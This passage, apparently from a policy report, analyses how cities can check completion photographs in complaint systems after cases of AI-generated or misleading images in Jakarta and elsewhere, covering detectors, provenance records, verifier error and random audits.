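Even an unaltered completion photograph can mislead a verifier. It may show another street, the right street on another day, or the one clean corner of a dirty site. A city therefore needs to check whether each photograph is genuine, whether it shows the right place at the right time, and whether somebody did the work.

A photograph that fails one check may still pass another. Kolkata's picture was made with AI, but reporters later found that the pond it showed was clean. In South Jakarta, the doubt was about when the photographs were taken. VOI's *Sudinhub Jaksel apologizes for manipulating photos of follow-up to JAKI complaints* reports that the area's transport office apologised for a complaint follow-up on 10 April 2026, days after the Kalisari scandal. A social media post had pointed out a time difference between the photographs. The headline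 uses the word "manipulating", but the office's head, Bernad Octavianus Pasaribu, admitted only to shortcomings in administrative reporting. He said officers regularly dealt with illegal parking and street vendors at that spot. If he is right, the photographs could show real work done at some other time. The office still gave warning letters to the head of the Mampang Prapatan district transport unit and to the staff involved.

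The table shows which questions each technical control can help to answer.

| Control | Is the image genuine? | Right place and time? | Was the work done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live capture | Makes a fake harder to submit | Yes, if the phone's data are sound | No |
| Time and location data | No | Yes, unless someone falsified them | No |
| Comparison with the resident's photograph | Sometimes | Usually the place | Sometimes |
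| Search for reused images | No | Can expose an old picture | No |
| Provenance record | Yes, if the record is intact | Partly | No |
| AI-image detector | Gives a score, not an answer | No | No |

### Taking the picture inside the app

Live capture prevents officers from submitting stored pictures. The officer opens the complaint in the official app, which turns on the camera. When she takes the picture, the app attaches the complaint number, time and location, and sends everything to the city's server. The server should also record when the picture arrived, because a phone's clock can be wrong.

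This would probably have stopped the Kalisari picture, which somebody made before uploading it. It wouldn't stop an officer from standing where the parked cars are out of view, or from photographing a picture instead of the street, because in both cases the camera takes a real photograph at the time the app records.

The app also has to work where there is no signal. It can store the picture in a locked file and send it later, but this leaves more time for tampering. The city needs another way to accept evidence if the camera fails. If it allows ordinary uploads in emergencies, officers who want to submit false pictures will often claim an emergency, so the city should track how often each office uses the exception.

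### Times and locations

Software can calculate the distance between the locations attached to the resident's report and the completion photograph, then flag the closure if they are too far apart. Choosing the limit is difficult because a phone's position may be wrong by tens of metres among tall buildings. With a limit of 10 metres, the software would flag many honest officers, but with a limit of 100 metres it would accept a photograph taken in the next alley. The resident's location may also be imprecise if she photographed a blocked drain from across the road.

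Timestamps allow a similar check. The completion photograph should be later than the complaint, and the gap between the "before" and "after" photographs should be long enough for the job, since a crew can't clear a row of parked cars in ten seconds. But a wrong timestamp can also come from a badly set clock or a delayed upload. VOI doesn't report how large the difference in South Jakarta was or what caused it.

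Both checks assume that the phone supplies true data. In Gurugram, the municipal corporation's portal recorded an assistant sanitary inspector as present at his post on 9 April 2026. Officials who went there did not find him, and he admitted by phone that he was at home. According to The Indian Express, an internal inquiry found that he had falsified his location despite the official attendance app's security features. This was an attendance record, but a complaint app would depend on the same kind of phone data.

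A city can make falsification harder by looking for impossible journeys, such as two closures 10 kilometres apart within three minutes. An officer who falsifies a plausible location would pass that test. In Gurugram, exposing the false record took a visit and a phone call.

### Comparing the two photographs

The resident's photograph is the best available record of the problem, and software can compare it with the officer's. One method finds distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a gate or the top of a pole, and matches them. If enough matches fit a single change of camera position, the two photographs probably show the same place. A separate model can then check for the reported problem, for instance by counting the cars in each photograph.

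Matching the "before" and "after" photographs may fail if one shows the place at noon and the other at night, or if both are close-ups of asphalt. Some complaints have no usable photograph. An "after" photograph made by editing the "before" one will match, because the background is the same.

For that reason, the software should also flag photographs that match too well. Walls and poles should be in the same place in both pictures, but people, shadows and traffic should have moved. The Jakarta Post noticed a motorcyclist in the same position in both Kalisari pictures, a detail this kind of check could find. The check doesn't depend on which AI tool made the image, so it wouldn't go out of date when a new tool appeared. However, a careful forger could avoid it by starting from a different photograph.

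Residents can check the photographs themselves. Jakarta Smart City's *Tracking and Reading CRM Reports* explains that they can follow a complaint by its report number and see photographic evidence once it is complete. Unlike software at the office, a resident can compare the picture with the street itself, but only if she opens the report while the difference is still visible.

### Searching for reused images

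An officer can submit one photograph of a clean drain for ten different drains. Software can catch this by giving each photograph a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that changes only a little if the officer crops or compresses the picture, and comparing it with those of earlier photographs. An ordinary file fingerprint would miss the edited copies because it changes completely after any such edit.

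One simple version shrinks the photograph to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. It then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives eight comparisons per row and 64 yes-or-no answers in total. If two photographs differ in only a few of these answers, one is probably a copy of the other.

Comparing every new photograph with older ones can produce many false matches. If a city checks 20,000 new photographs against 240,000 from the past year (invented figures), it makes 4.8 billion comparisons. Even if only one in a million matches unrelated photographs by accident, the city gets 4,800 false matches. Limiting the search to photographs from the same office would remove most of them. Some true matches are also innocent, because an officer who clears one heap of rubbish may use the same photograph to close three complaints about it.

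The search is worth having because it costs little to run and the verifier can easily check a match by comparing the two photographs side by side. However, it can't find a picture that nobody has submitted before, and AI tools can produce a new one for every complaint.

### Provenance records

A provenance record is signed data attached to an image that identifies the device that made the image and lists later edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The camera or app calculates a fingerprint of the image, puts it in a record with details such as the device and time, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If somebody changes the image without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches the image. Editing software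 that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, which can record the use of AI.

Google began adding these records to photographs on its Pixel 10 phones in 2025, but many of the phones that field crews carry don't create them. Many websites and messaging apps also remove them when someone sends a picture. A missing record is therefore almost no help in judging whether a picture from the open internet is genuine.

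A city is in a better position because it controls both the app and the server. The app could sign each photograph as the officer takes it, and the server could refuse any photograph without a valid signature. This would protect the picture between the camera and the verifier, but the app would still sign a misleading picture, such as one of the wrong drain, and any false location the phone supplied.

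### AI-image detectors

A detector is a classifier trained on real and AI-made pictures. It gives each new picture a score, and the city flags pictures that score above a threshold it chooses. Many detectors depend on patterns in fine detail, such as the noise from a camera's sensor or regular traces left by an image generator.

Compression removes much of that detail. The common JPEG format divides a picture into small blocks and stores the finest variations in each block only roughly because people hardly notice them. The phone compresses the photograph once, a messaging app may shrink and compress it again, and the complaint platform may do so a third time. Phones also use AI to sharpen and smooth photographs, which can make a genuine one look artificial to a detector.

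Published tests show that fake-image detectors do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested existing detectors on material that had circulated online in 2024. It reports AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. For openly available image detectors, AUC was 45% lower than on older test sets, so a detector with an AUC near 1 would fall to about 0.55. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

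*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), reports tests under conditions closer to those of a complaint platform. The researchers passed images through social media several times, or made physical or on-screen copies and digitised those. They then tested 17 detectors and ten models that process both images and text, and found clear limits in their performance.

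Neither test used pictures of drains and pavements taken by city crews. Both are older than the image tools available in late 2026, and detectors have also changed since then. A city should therefore run its own test before buying a detector. It could take completion photographs from sites that inspectors have visited, alter copies of some, run all the images through its own platform's compression and count the detector's mistakes.

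### Most flags can be wrong even with a good detector

Suppose a city closes 20,000 complaints in a month, 100 of them with fabricated images. Its detector catches 90% of the fabricated images and wrongly flags 2% of the other closures. (These figures are invented, and the detector is probably better than many that a city could buy.) The detector flags 90 of the 100 closures with fabricated images and 398 of the other 19,900. Only 90 of the 488 flagged closures, about 18%, have fabricated images.

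The detector wrongly flags only 2% of the honest photographs, but there are 199 honest photographs for every fabricated one. The other rows show what happens if the number of fabrications or the quality of the detector changes.

| Illustration, 20,000 closures | Fabricated images | Found | Honest images flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 100 | 90 | 398 | 488 | 18% |
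| Same detector, fewer fabrications | 10 | 9 | 400 | 409 | 2% |
| Same detector, more fabrications | 1,000 | 900 | 380 | 1,280 | 70% |
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 60 | 995 | 1,055 | 6% |
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

The first three rows use the same detector, yet the share of flags that are correct ranges from 2% to 70%. A supplier can't tell a city in advance how far to trust a flag, because that depends on how many fabricated images the city's staff submit, which nobody knows. In the last row, the city flags only the highest scores, so it gets far fewer false alarms but misses 40 fabricated images instead of 10.

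A closure can be false even if the detector doesn't flag it. If officers also falsely closed 900 complaints with genuine but misleading photographs, the detector would flag those only by accident. Leaving aside such accidental flags, it would find 90 of 1,000 false closures in the first row. Putting a green tick beside every unflagged photograph would be a mistake, because verifiers might take it as proof that somebody had done the work.

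### A visit, but not a sanction

An 18% chance that an image is fabricated is a good reason to send someone to the site. The 488 flagged closures include 90 with fabricated images, while the city would expect to find only two or three by visiting 488 closures at random. Random visits are still necessary for estimating how common false closures are. At an hour each, visits to the flagged closures would take a little more than three full-time staff. Someone should go within a day or two, since parked cars may leave or come back.

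If the inspector finds the problem still there, the city should reopen the complaint, whether or not the picture is genuine. The resident shouldn't have to wait for the city to settle that question before the rubbish is removed. If the site is clean, the complaint can stay closed while the city asks the officer about the picture.

The same 18% is far too low to justify punishing officers just because the detector flagged their photographs. If the city disciplined officers for every flagged photograph, it would punish them over 398 honest photographs as well as 90 fabricated ones. In Jakarta, where the governor has threatened on-the-spot dismissal, officers could lose their jobs over honest photographs.

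Waiting for a second flag doesn't solve this. If each photograph has an independent 2% chance of a false flag, an honest worker who submits 40 photographs in a month has about a 55% chance of getting at least one. The mistakes may not be independent, though. A worker whose cheap phone smooths every picture could get repeated false flags and look guilty.

Even a site visit that finds the problem unresolved doesn't show who is at fault. The problem may have returned after honest work, and the person whose account sent the picture may not have made it, as the governor suspected in the Kalisari case. Before sanctioning anyone, the city should examine the original file and upload log, inspect the site and hear the worker's explanation. Gurugram at least held a hearing first. Kalisari's head had already warned the worker when she said it was unclear why he had used AI, according to The Straits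 Times' *Jakarta officials under fire for using AI image in addressing complaint*.

### What Jakarta has promised and what is in use

In April 2026, Jakarta promised image checks that included live capture and a detector, but neither Surapati nor VOI gave a launch date. VOI reported that the city also planned to train field officers and encourage agency heads to monitor incoming reports more actively.

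Capital FM reported that the city was introducing AI by September to analyse completion photographs. The article doesn't specify whether the software detects fabricated images or checks that a photograph shows a cleared street, how much of the city it covers, or how often it is wrong. Ponirin Ariadi, who heads Jakarta Smart City, and his colleagues acknowledged that manipulated images and deepfakes were a challenge. The Capital FM article doesn't mention live capture, and no public source seems to confirm that officers are using it.

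The Jakarta Provincial Government lists "EWS Validation" among its 2026 additions to CRM. EWS is the city's label for large jobs that need more time to complete.

The city otherwise enforces a seven-day limit on follow-up, according to Jakarta Smart City (2025), so an office has a reason to claim that a job is large. "EWS Validation" therefore most likely means that someone checks those claims. The city doesn't appear to have published a description of the feature, but the meaning of EWS has no connection with photographs, so counting it as one of the image checks promised in April would be wrong.

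An older part of CRM may be more useful. On 4 April 2021, the city launched a version with a feature called Verification alongside the Government Affairs Bureau's usual validation (Jakarta Smart City, 2021). Jakarta Smart City's *A Glimpse of Cepat Respon Masyarakat (CRM) New Version* explains that Verification is for cases that need a field visit. So for more than five years the bureau has had a way to learn what a site looks like, though the city hasn't published how often the bureau uses it. Cases flagged by a detector could go straight into Verification without a new procedure.

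Street cameras might help with some complaints. Ariadi told Capital FM that Jakarta aims to have about 30,000 CCTV cameras within two to three years, and that their software can count vehicles. A camera that overlooks a blocked pavement could show whether the cars had gone. Cameras would be little help with a drain in a back alley, and using them to check an officer's work would mean watching everyone else on the street too.

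### What tighter checks ask of field workers

Live capture takes a worker little time. If it added two minutes to each of 20,000 closures a month, the total across the city would be about 670 hours. Practical difficulties are likely to matter more. Somebody has to pay for mobile data and a phone that can run the app. A worker may have to stand in traffic to match the angle of the resident's photograph, or wait at a site until the upload finishes.

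Location data are more intrusive. To check a completion photograph, the city needs only the phone's location when the worker takes the picture. An app that collects location continuously would also let a supervisor follow her to lunch or home. Officials would obviously be tempted to use the data to check attendance, since Gurugram already runs a location-based attendance app. A sensible rule would let the app record location only while its camera is open, restrict who can see the record, and require its deletion once the complaint can no longer be reopened.

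Photographs can also expose workers to harm. The Kalisari pictures included a figure of a maintenance worker and ended up on social media. A worker who photographs cars on a narrow street may face the cars' owners again the next day. The city can reduce the risk by not requiring workers to appear in the picture and by blurring faces in the copy that residents see.

These checks would burden some workers who lack the power to do the job. If the transport office sends a parking complaint back and a maintenance worker gets it, live capture makes it harder for him to pretend that the cars have gone, but he still cannot move them. The app should let him submit a photograph of the cars still there, mark the job as not done and send it to an office that can tow them.

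## Why several human checks can miss the same false closure

Jakarta's Government Affairs Bureau has to verify an average of 20,857 follow-ups a month, according to Suciati, or 948 a day over 22 working days. The city doesn't appear to have published how many verifiers it employs. If there were ten, each working 7.5 hours a day, they would have about four minutes and 45 seconds for each follow-up. This estimate allows no time for breaks or for follow-ups that come back after a rejection.

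In under five minutes, a verifier can read the complaint, compare two photographs and look up the location on a map, but she can't also phone the resident and wait for the office to answer a question. According to VOI, the volume of complaints makes it hard to ensure that evidence from the field is valid.

The verifiers can spend more time on some cases than on others. If they spent three minutes on 95% of closures, they would have about 38 minutes for each of the other 47. That is long enough for a few phone calls, but not for a trip across Jakarta. They would also have to pick the right 47, and someone who has fallen behind by mid-afternoon has a strong reason to pick none, since approving a closure is probably quicker than rejecting one and explaining why.

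Hiring more verifiers would give each of them more time per case, but having several people check every closure may achieve very little.

### Three verifiers and one file

Suppose three verifiers check every closure, and each catches 80% of the false ones. (The rates in this example are invented.) If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a miss by one verifier makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of false closures.

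Now suppose that nobody could recognise half of the false closures from the file. The photograph might show a clean drain that looks just like the blocked one. If all three verifiers see only the file, 500 of every 1,000 false closures pass however carefully they look. The verifiers still let through 0.8% of the other 500, which is four, so 504 pass in total, or 50.4%.

In general:

share that passes = u + (1 − u) × (1 − c)ⁿ

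Here u is the share of false closures that nobody can recognise from the file, c is the share of the rest that each verifier catches, and n is the number of verifiers.

| Verifiers who see the same file (invented rates) | Passes if all false closures are recognisable | Passes if half are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 10 | Almost none | 50% |

If verifiers cannot recognise half of all false closures, adding a third verifier stops only 16 more out of every 1,000. At Jakarta's volume, and at the same four minutes and 45 seconds per case, the extra check would take about 1,650 hours a month, which is the work of ten full-time staff.

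A weaker check that uses different information can stop many more false closures than a third verifier. Suppose the city keeps two verifiers and replaces the third with a message asking each resident whether the problem is gone. If residents object to 40% of the false closures that reach them, regardless of how convincing the file looks, the share that passes falls from 52% to 31.2%. Residents catch only half the share that a verifier is supposed to catch, but they stop 208 false closures per 1,000, compared with 16 for the third verifier.

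### Do people miss the same things?

A city can estimate how much its verifiers' mistakes overlap. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) devised a method for a simpler task. They asked people whether a letter T was hidden among Ls, and in their main experiments they showed each screen twice. Let P1 and P2 be a person's miss rates on the two showings. If her misses are random, she should miss a share P1 × P2 of the Ts both times. If something about a particular screen causes the miss, she will tend to miss the same T again, and the share missed both times rises towards the smaller of P1 and P2.

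With white letters on plain grey, nearly all the misses were random. The researchers then varied the brightness of the letters and put them on a noisy background that roughly imitated a mammogram. Only some of the misses were then random, and people were especially likely to miss the faint Ts twice. Each experiment had only about 20 participants and compared two looks by the same person, not looks by two colleagues. Still, the result suggests that a second look helps most with obvious false closures and least with subtle ones.

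To apply the method, a city could give two verifiers the same 500 closures that inspectors have found to be false. Suppose each verifier misses 100, or 20% (invented figures). If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss about 20 of the same closures. Suppose instead that they both miss 60, so that P12, the share missed by both, is 12%. Li and colleagues' formula gives the share that is practically impossible to find:

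d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12) = (0.12 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.12) ≈ 11%

Under this model, a third verifier with the same ability would lower the share that passes only from 12% to about 11.2%. The city would do better to find out what the 60 closures have in common.

Research on whether a second person improves a search is inconclusive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which a second reader reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it didn't. The second study may be the one that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes, in which two searchers worked together. People who confer can talk each other out of a doubt, so a city that wants two opinions should collect them separately.

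### When false closures are rare

A verifier who handles 95 closures a day will see about one false closure a day if 1% are false, and one every two weeks if 0.1% are. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people become "disturbingly inaccurate" when they search for rare targets. In a mock baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe write that people can miss 30–40% of targets that appear in 1–2% of searches.

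Extremely rare targets can be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by the psychologist Stephen Mitroff in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Many of these experiments used untrained people. In one baggage experiment, the volunteers looked only for guns and knives because bombs are too difficult for beginners, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. But experience doesn't remove the problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, which summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers during their normal clinical work and 12% of the same cancers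 when the set contained many more cancers.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to distinguish them from other items didn't reliably change, but people needed more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, though smaller studies reported more extreme increases, a possible sign of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to wandering attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. If they are right, shorter shifts might help verifiers more than reminders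 to be suspicious.

Some studies found that people didn't miss more targets when the targets were rare. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, this was true even of novices, though the researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy. Verifiers might likewise catch crude fakes even when they are rare.

It is unclear how much of this applies to complaints. Someone screening bags looks for a small object in a cluttered picture, while a verifier usually judges whether the whole picture shows that the complaint was resolved. Comparing "before" and "after" photographs is closer to matching faces, where, as Caruso and colleagues note, one study found the effect only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Verifiers seldom get that feedback. The review also cites experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one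 kind became rarer, they began to include milder examples of it, which is the opposite of overlooking them.

Verifiers who rarely see a false closure might approve too many closures, or they might start rejecting slightly blurry photographs of work that was really done. A city would have to test its own staff to find out which.

### When software gives an opinion

Automation bias probably doesn't explain the Kalisari approval. AI made the picture, but no published account mentions software advising the verifier to accept it. The bias would matter more once a detector's score appeared beside each photograph.

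Experiments don't show that people always defer to a machine. In one pair of studies, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They did tend to follow predictions of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

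*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to police. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

Complaint verifiers might defer to software more than people doing these tasks, because they have less information to compare with the software's assessment. A police officer has experience of the streets in question, and a reader can weigh evidence about a teacher, but a verifier often knows nothing about a drain except what is in the file.

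If verifiers behave like the police officers, a detector would help less than its accuracy suggests. Nearly all closures look fine to a verifier, so a "no problem found" result would confirm what she already thinks, while a warning would contradict it. She may also have seen many false alarms that week. She should therefore enter her own decision before the screen shows the score. If her decision differs from the detector's result, the case should go to someone who can get more information, because she would have nothing new to consider if asked to think again.

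The teacher experiments also suggest that a verifier may trust a photograph from an office with a good reputation but doubt the same photograph from an office in a poor district. Hiding the office's name when she first looks at the photographs would reduce that risk, whether or not the city uses automation. She would still need the name later to judge whether the office had the power to do the job.

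### A joke photograph in Spokane

A false picture can also get past several people when no software recommends it. On 1 July, police in Spokane, Washington, announced that they had arrested a man over the killing of a small dog. The dog turned out to be injured but alive, and the department released a photograph of a smiling officer holding a dachshund with a leg in a cast. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated images fool Spokane city officials twice in six days* reported that the officer was real but AI had generated everything else.

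Detectives had made the picture as a joke, but it reached a supervisor who thought it was genuine. When a communications official asked for photographs of the incident, the supervisor passed it on, and the department sent it to the media. The police then asked the media not to run it, but only because the officer worked undercover. The Spokesman-Review cropped the officer out and printed a small image of the dog.

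The full picture contained plenty of clues. The officer's sidearm looked like a flintlock pistol, boxes in the garage advertised "BEASY" energy drinks, and the dog already had a cast although the officer had supposedly just rescued it. The cropping would have hidden most of these clues from the newspaper's readers.

Each person seems to have taken the previous person's word that the picture was real. More people saw it than would see most closures in Jakarta, but none of them checked whether it was taken at the scene. The detectives knew the answer but didn't pass it on with the picture. A caption naming the photographer might have stopped the picture at the first handover.

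The same week, the city promoted a clock-tower ceremony with a poster that closely copied a sticker by a local artist, Matthew Clinard. A parks employee had made the poster with AI and hadn't disclosed this, although city policy required it. City officials said almost nobody else in the city government knew until Clinard recognised his own style and posted about it. He had information that the staff who shared the poster lacked.

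Neither picture was evidence of completed work, and nobody in the police case meant to deceive the public. A worker faking a photo of a cleared street would avoid obvious mistakes like the pistol. But a complaint passes along a similar chain, from a worker to a supervisor to a central bureau, and an approval at one stage can persuade the next person that someone has already checked. As an invented example, suppose three independent verifiers could each catch 80% of recognisable false closures, but each catches only 60% because they count on the other two. The share that gets past all three rises eightfold, from 0.8% to 6.4%.

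### Does a human check make bad tools look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely too much on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He thinks the evidence suggests they can't.

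He then argues that such policies can do harm. If a law allows a faulty tool as long as a person reviews its output, an agency can adopt the tool without fixing it. The reviewer makes the arrangement look safe, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Workload makes this worse. He told the Financial Times that overseers often have "many cases to review" and a tight schedule (comments reproduced by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

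Before the agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

Even a poor check can be better for residents than none. If 1% of Jakarta's 948 daily closures were false and verifiers caught 40% of them (both rates are invented), they would stop about four false closures a day. Green's proposal would let a city keep its verifiers, but the city couldn't use them as a reason to trust a tool unless someone had measured what they catch.

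A defender of human review could also point to the Dutch police officers, who didn't follow the software blindly. The researchers thought this could help officers correct faulty recommendations. But they noted that people who accept only the advice they agree with will keep their own biases even if the software is fair. Both findings fit Green's demand for evidence, because they show that a reviewer's usefulness depends on what she already believes.

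A more serious problem with his proposal is that a public review of every duplicate finder and address checker would take months and attract little interest. A city could reserve the full procedure for tools that can close a complaint or lead to an accusation against a worker, and publish a short test result for the rest.

Green's argument doesn't apply directly to Jakarta's verifiers, who mostly oversee other officials, but its point about false reassurance still applies. Approval by a central bureau makes a 97.8% resolution rate look more trustworthy, but the city hasn't published what share of false closures the bureau catches.

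### Giving each check different information

Judging by the calculations, it seems best to organise the checks around the information each person or program can get. The software should do the comparisons that people do badly, and each person should have at least one source of information that the others lack.

| Who checks | What they can use | Example of a false closure they could catch |
|---|---|---|
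| Software | Times, locations and every earlier photograph | The same picture submitted for two drains |
| Verifier | The complaint's wording and history, and each office's duties | A warning to drivers, closed as if the cars had gone |
| Resident | The street itself | Cars that are still on the pavement |
| Inspector | Access to the site, with no stake in the job | A blocked drain behind a warehouse |

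An inspector can't visit 948 sites a day, so the verifier needs an option other than "approve" or "reject", such as "can't tell from the file". In Jakarta, choosing it could send the case to the existing Verification step for a field visit. Without that option, a verifier who can't tell from the file has to guess, and a convincing photograph will usually lead her to approve.

If two people review the same file, the second shouldn't see the first decision until she has made her own. The platform should also count how often they disagree, because two verifiers who always agree may both be excellent or may both be approving everything.

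### Test cases hidden in the queue

Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require airports to test baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection. The system adds an image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener at once if she has spotted it. A screener whose monthly score falls below a standard has to take more training. A complaint platform could similarly test the people who check closures, using false closures that inspectors have already confirmed.

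Suppose the city adds ten such cases to the queue every working day, one for each of ten verifiers. Checking them would take about 17 hours of staff time a month. After 22 working days, the city would have 220 results, enough to estimate a true catch rate of 80% to within about five percentage points. Each verifier would have only 22 results, and a margin of about 17 points either way is too wide for ranking verifiers or punishing the lowest scorer. Individual scores should accumulate for several months before the city uses them for either purpose.

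Test cases might also help people find more of the real false closures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among similar letters, with a T present in 10% of 250 searches. In another block, they added 50 searches with feedback, either scattered through the block or grouped in the middle. All of the scattered searches contained a T, compared with half of the grouped ones. The students found more of the Ts in the regular searches when the block included the extra ones, and the two arrangements worked about equally well. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

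The benefit was narrow, however. When students in a later experiment had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the extra searches contained that letter. Testing verifiers only with AI-edited pictures might therefore make them no better at noticing an old photograph or one of the wrong street, so a city's test cases should include all three.

Ten planted cases a day may also be too few to improve anyone's attention. In the experiment, the scattered test searches made up a sixth of the block. To reach that share, Jakarta would have to add about 190 cases a day, which would occupy two of the ten verifiers full time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. A small number of planted cases is still worth having as a measurement, even if it doesn't change how anyone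 works.

More vigilance can mean more false alarms. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback increased detection, but false alarms rose too. In Jakarta, for every additional 1% of honest closures that checkers rejected, more than nine finished jobs a day would go back to the crews.

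The city should tell verifiers that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and the platform must never message residents about them. A perfect score shows only that a verifier catches false closures that are visible in the file, and inspectors would still have to find the rest.

### Making it safe to reject

A verifier who rejects a closure creates work for herself and trouble for an office that may be about to miss a deadline. If her manager counts cases per hour, she also falls behind her colleagues. The platform should therefore require about the same effort to approve as to reject, for instance by having her tick the evidence she relied on in either case. Her manager shouldn't set a daily quota of approvals, and offices should send their objections to the bureau, not to her.

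The field worker needs protection too. If his honest photograph is rejected as unclear, he should only need to supply a better one and should get enough time to do it. A penalty at this stage would give him a reason to submit the most convincing picture he can find, even if it isn't from the site. Penalties make more sense when a resident reopens a complaint and an inspector finds that nobody did the work.

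Rewarding verifiers for what they find is riskier. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. But paying verifiers for each rejection would encourage them to reject honest work. It would be safer to give them credit for finding the planted cases and deduct credit for wrongly rejecting genuine closures.

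### Who approved what, on which evidence

With a good approval log, an investigator could answer most of the questions left open by the published findings on Kalisari within minutes. An entry might read (all details invented): "Photograph taken by worker A at 10:14 and submitted by supervisor B at 11:02. Location 60 metres from the complaint. Verifier C viewed both photographs and the complaint history, saw no detector score, and approved at 15:32. Reason: pavement appears clear."

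The log should keep the exact image that the verifier saw, because a compressed copy may hide details visible in the original. It should also record which software warnings appeared on her screen, so the city can tell whether she ignored a warning or never received one. Nobody should be able to rewrite an entry later, so corrections should be added as new entries.

The log should record the photographer, the submitter and the approver separately because they may be three people. If several people share an account, the log will show the wrong name, so everyone who can submit or approve a closure needs their own login.

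Holding a named person responsible can be unfair if the log records only who gave the final approval. A verifier with 95 cases that day and one misleading photograph had little chance of noticing that the closure was false. The log should therefore include her caseload and the name of the manager who set it. If she marked the case "can't tell" and someone overruled her, the log should name that person beside the approval.

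## Auditing closed complaints by random sample

False closures look like true ones in a city's database, but the city can estimate how many there are by drawing a random sample of closed complaints and sending someone to look at each site. A few hundred complaints are enough for this audit sample, even if the city closes 20,000 a month.

### Drawing the cases and visiting the sites

Before anyone visits a site, the city has to write down what makes a closure false in each category. Inspectors checking parking complaints, for example, need to know whether a warning to the drivers is enough to close one. Offices in the same city can disagree about this. In Edmonton, Canada, city auditors found "multiple definitions" of what it means to close a 311 ticket, and some offices were closing tickets before completing them, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Audit raises questions about handling of 311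 calls* (2023).

Someone outside the responsible offices then draws the sample by computer from all complaints closed the day before, giving each the same chance. The draw has to come after closure because an office that knew in advance which complaints would get a visit could handle those carefully and neglect the rest. A city that wants 400 visits a month would draw about 18 complaints each working day.

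The inspector should visit within a day or two of the closure. After a longer delay, someone may have dumped new rubbish on a site that a crew had cleared, or a crew may have turned up late and made a false closure look true. The Telegraph Online had this problem with its late visits in Kolkata.

The inspector must not work for the office that closed the complaint. New York's housing department lets landlords certify that they have corrected violations. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Housing Preservation and Development’s Handling* called for stronger controls over these certifications and found that the department had no goal for re-inspecting the ones that didn't involve lead paint. A city that never re-inspects closed complaints similarly relies on an office's own assurance that the problem was corrected.

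At the site, the inspector should use the resident's report and photograph to judge whether the problem was fixed before she looks at the completion evidence, so that a convincing picture in that evidence doesn't sway her. If a gate is locked, or the report doesn't make clear which of three drains was blocked, she should record "cannot tell". She shouldn't swap the case for an easier one, because offices may be most tempted to skip work in places that are hard to reach.

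The city should publish the unclear cases too. Suppose inspectors visit 400 sites and find 360 true closures, 20 false ones and 20 that they can't judge. (The figures in all the worked examples are invented.) The share of false closures in the sample is 5% if all the unclear ones were true, and 10% if all of them were false.

### What a city can learn from 400 visits

Now suppose the inspectors get a clear answer at all 400 sites and find 20 false closures, or 5%. A different 400 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure, so the city should publish a range. One common choice is the Wilson interval:

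(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

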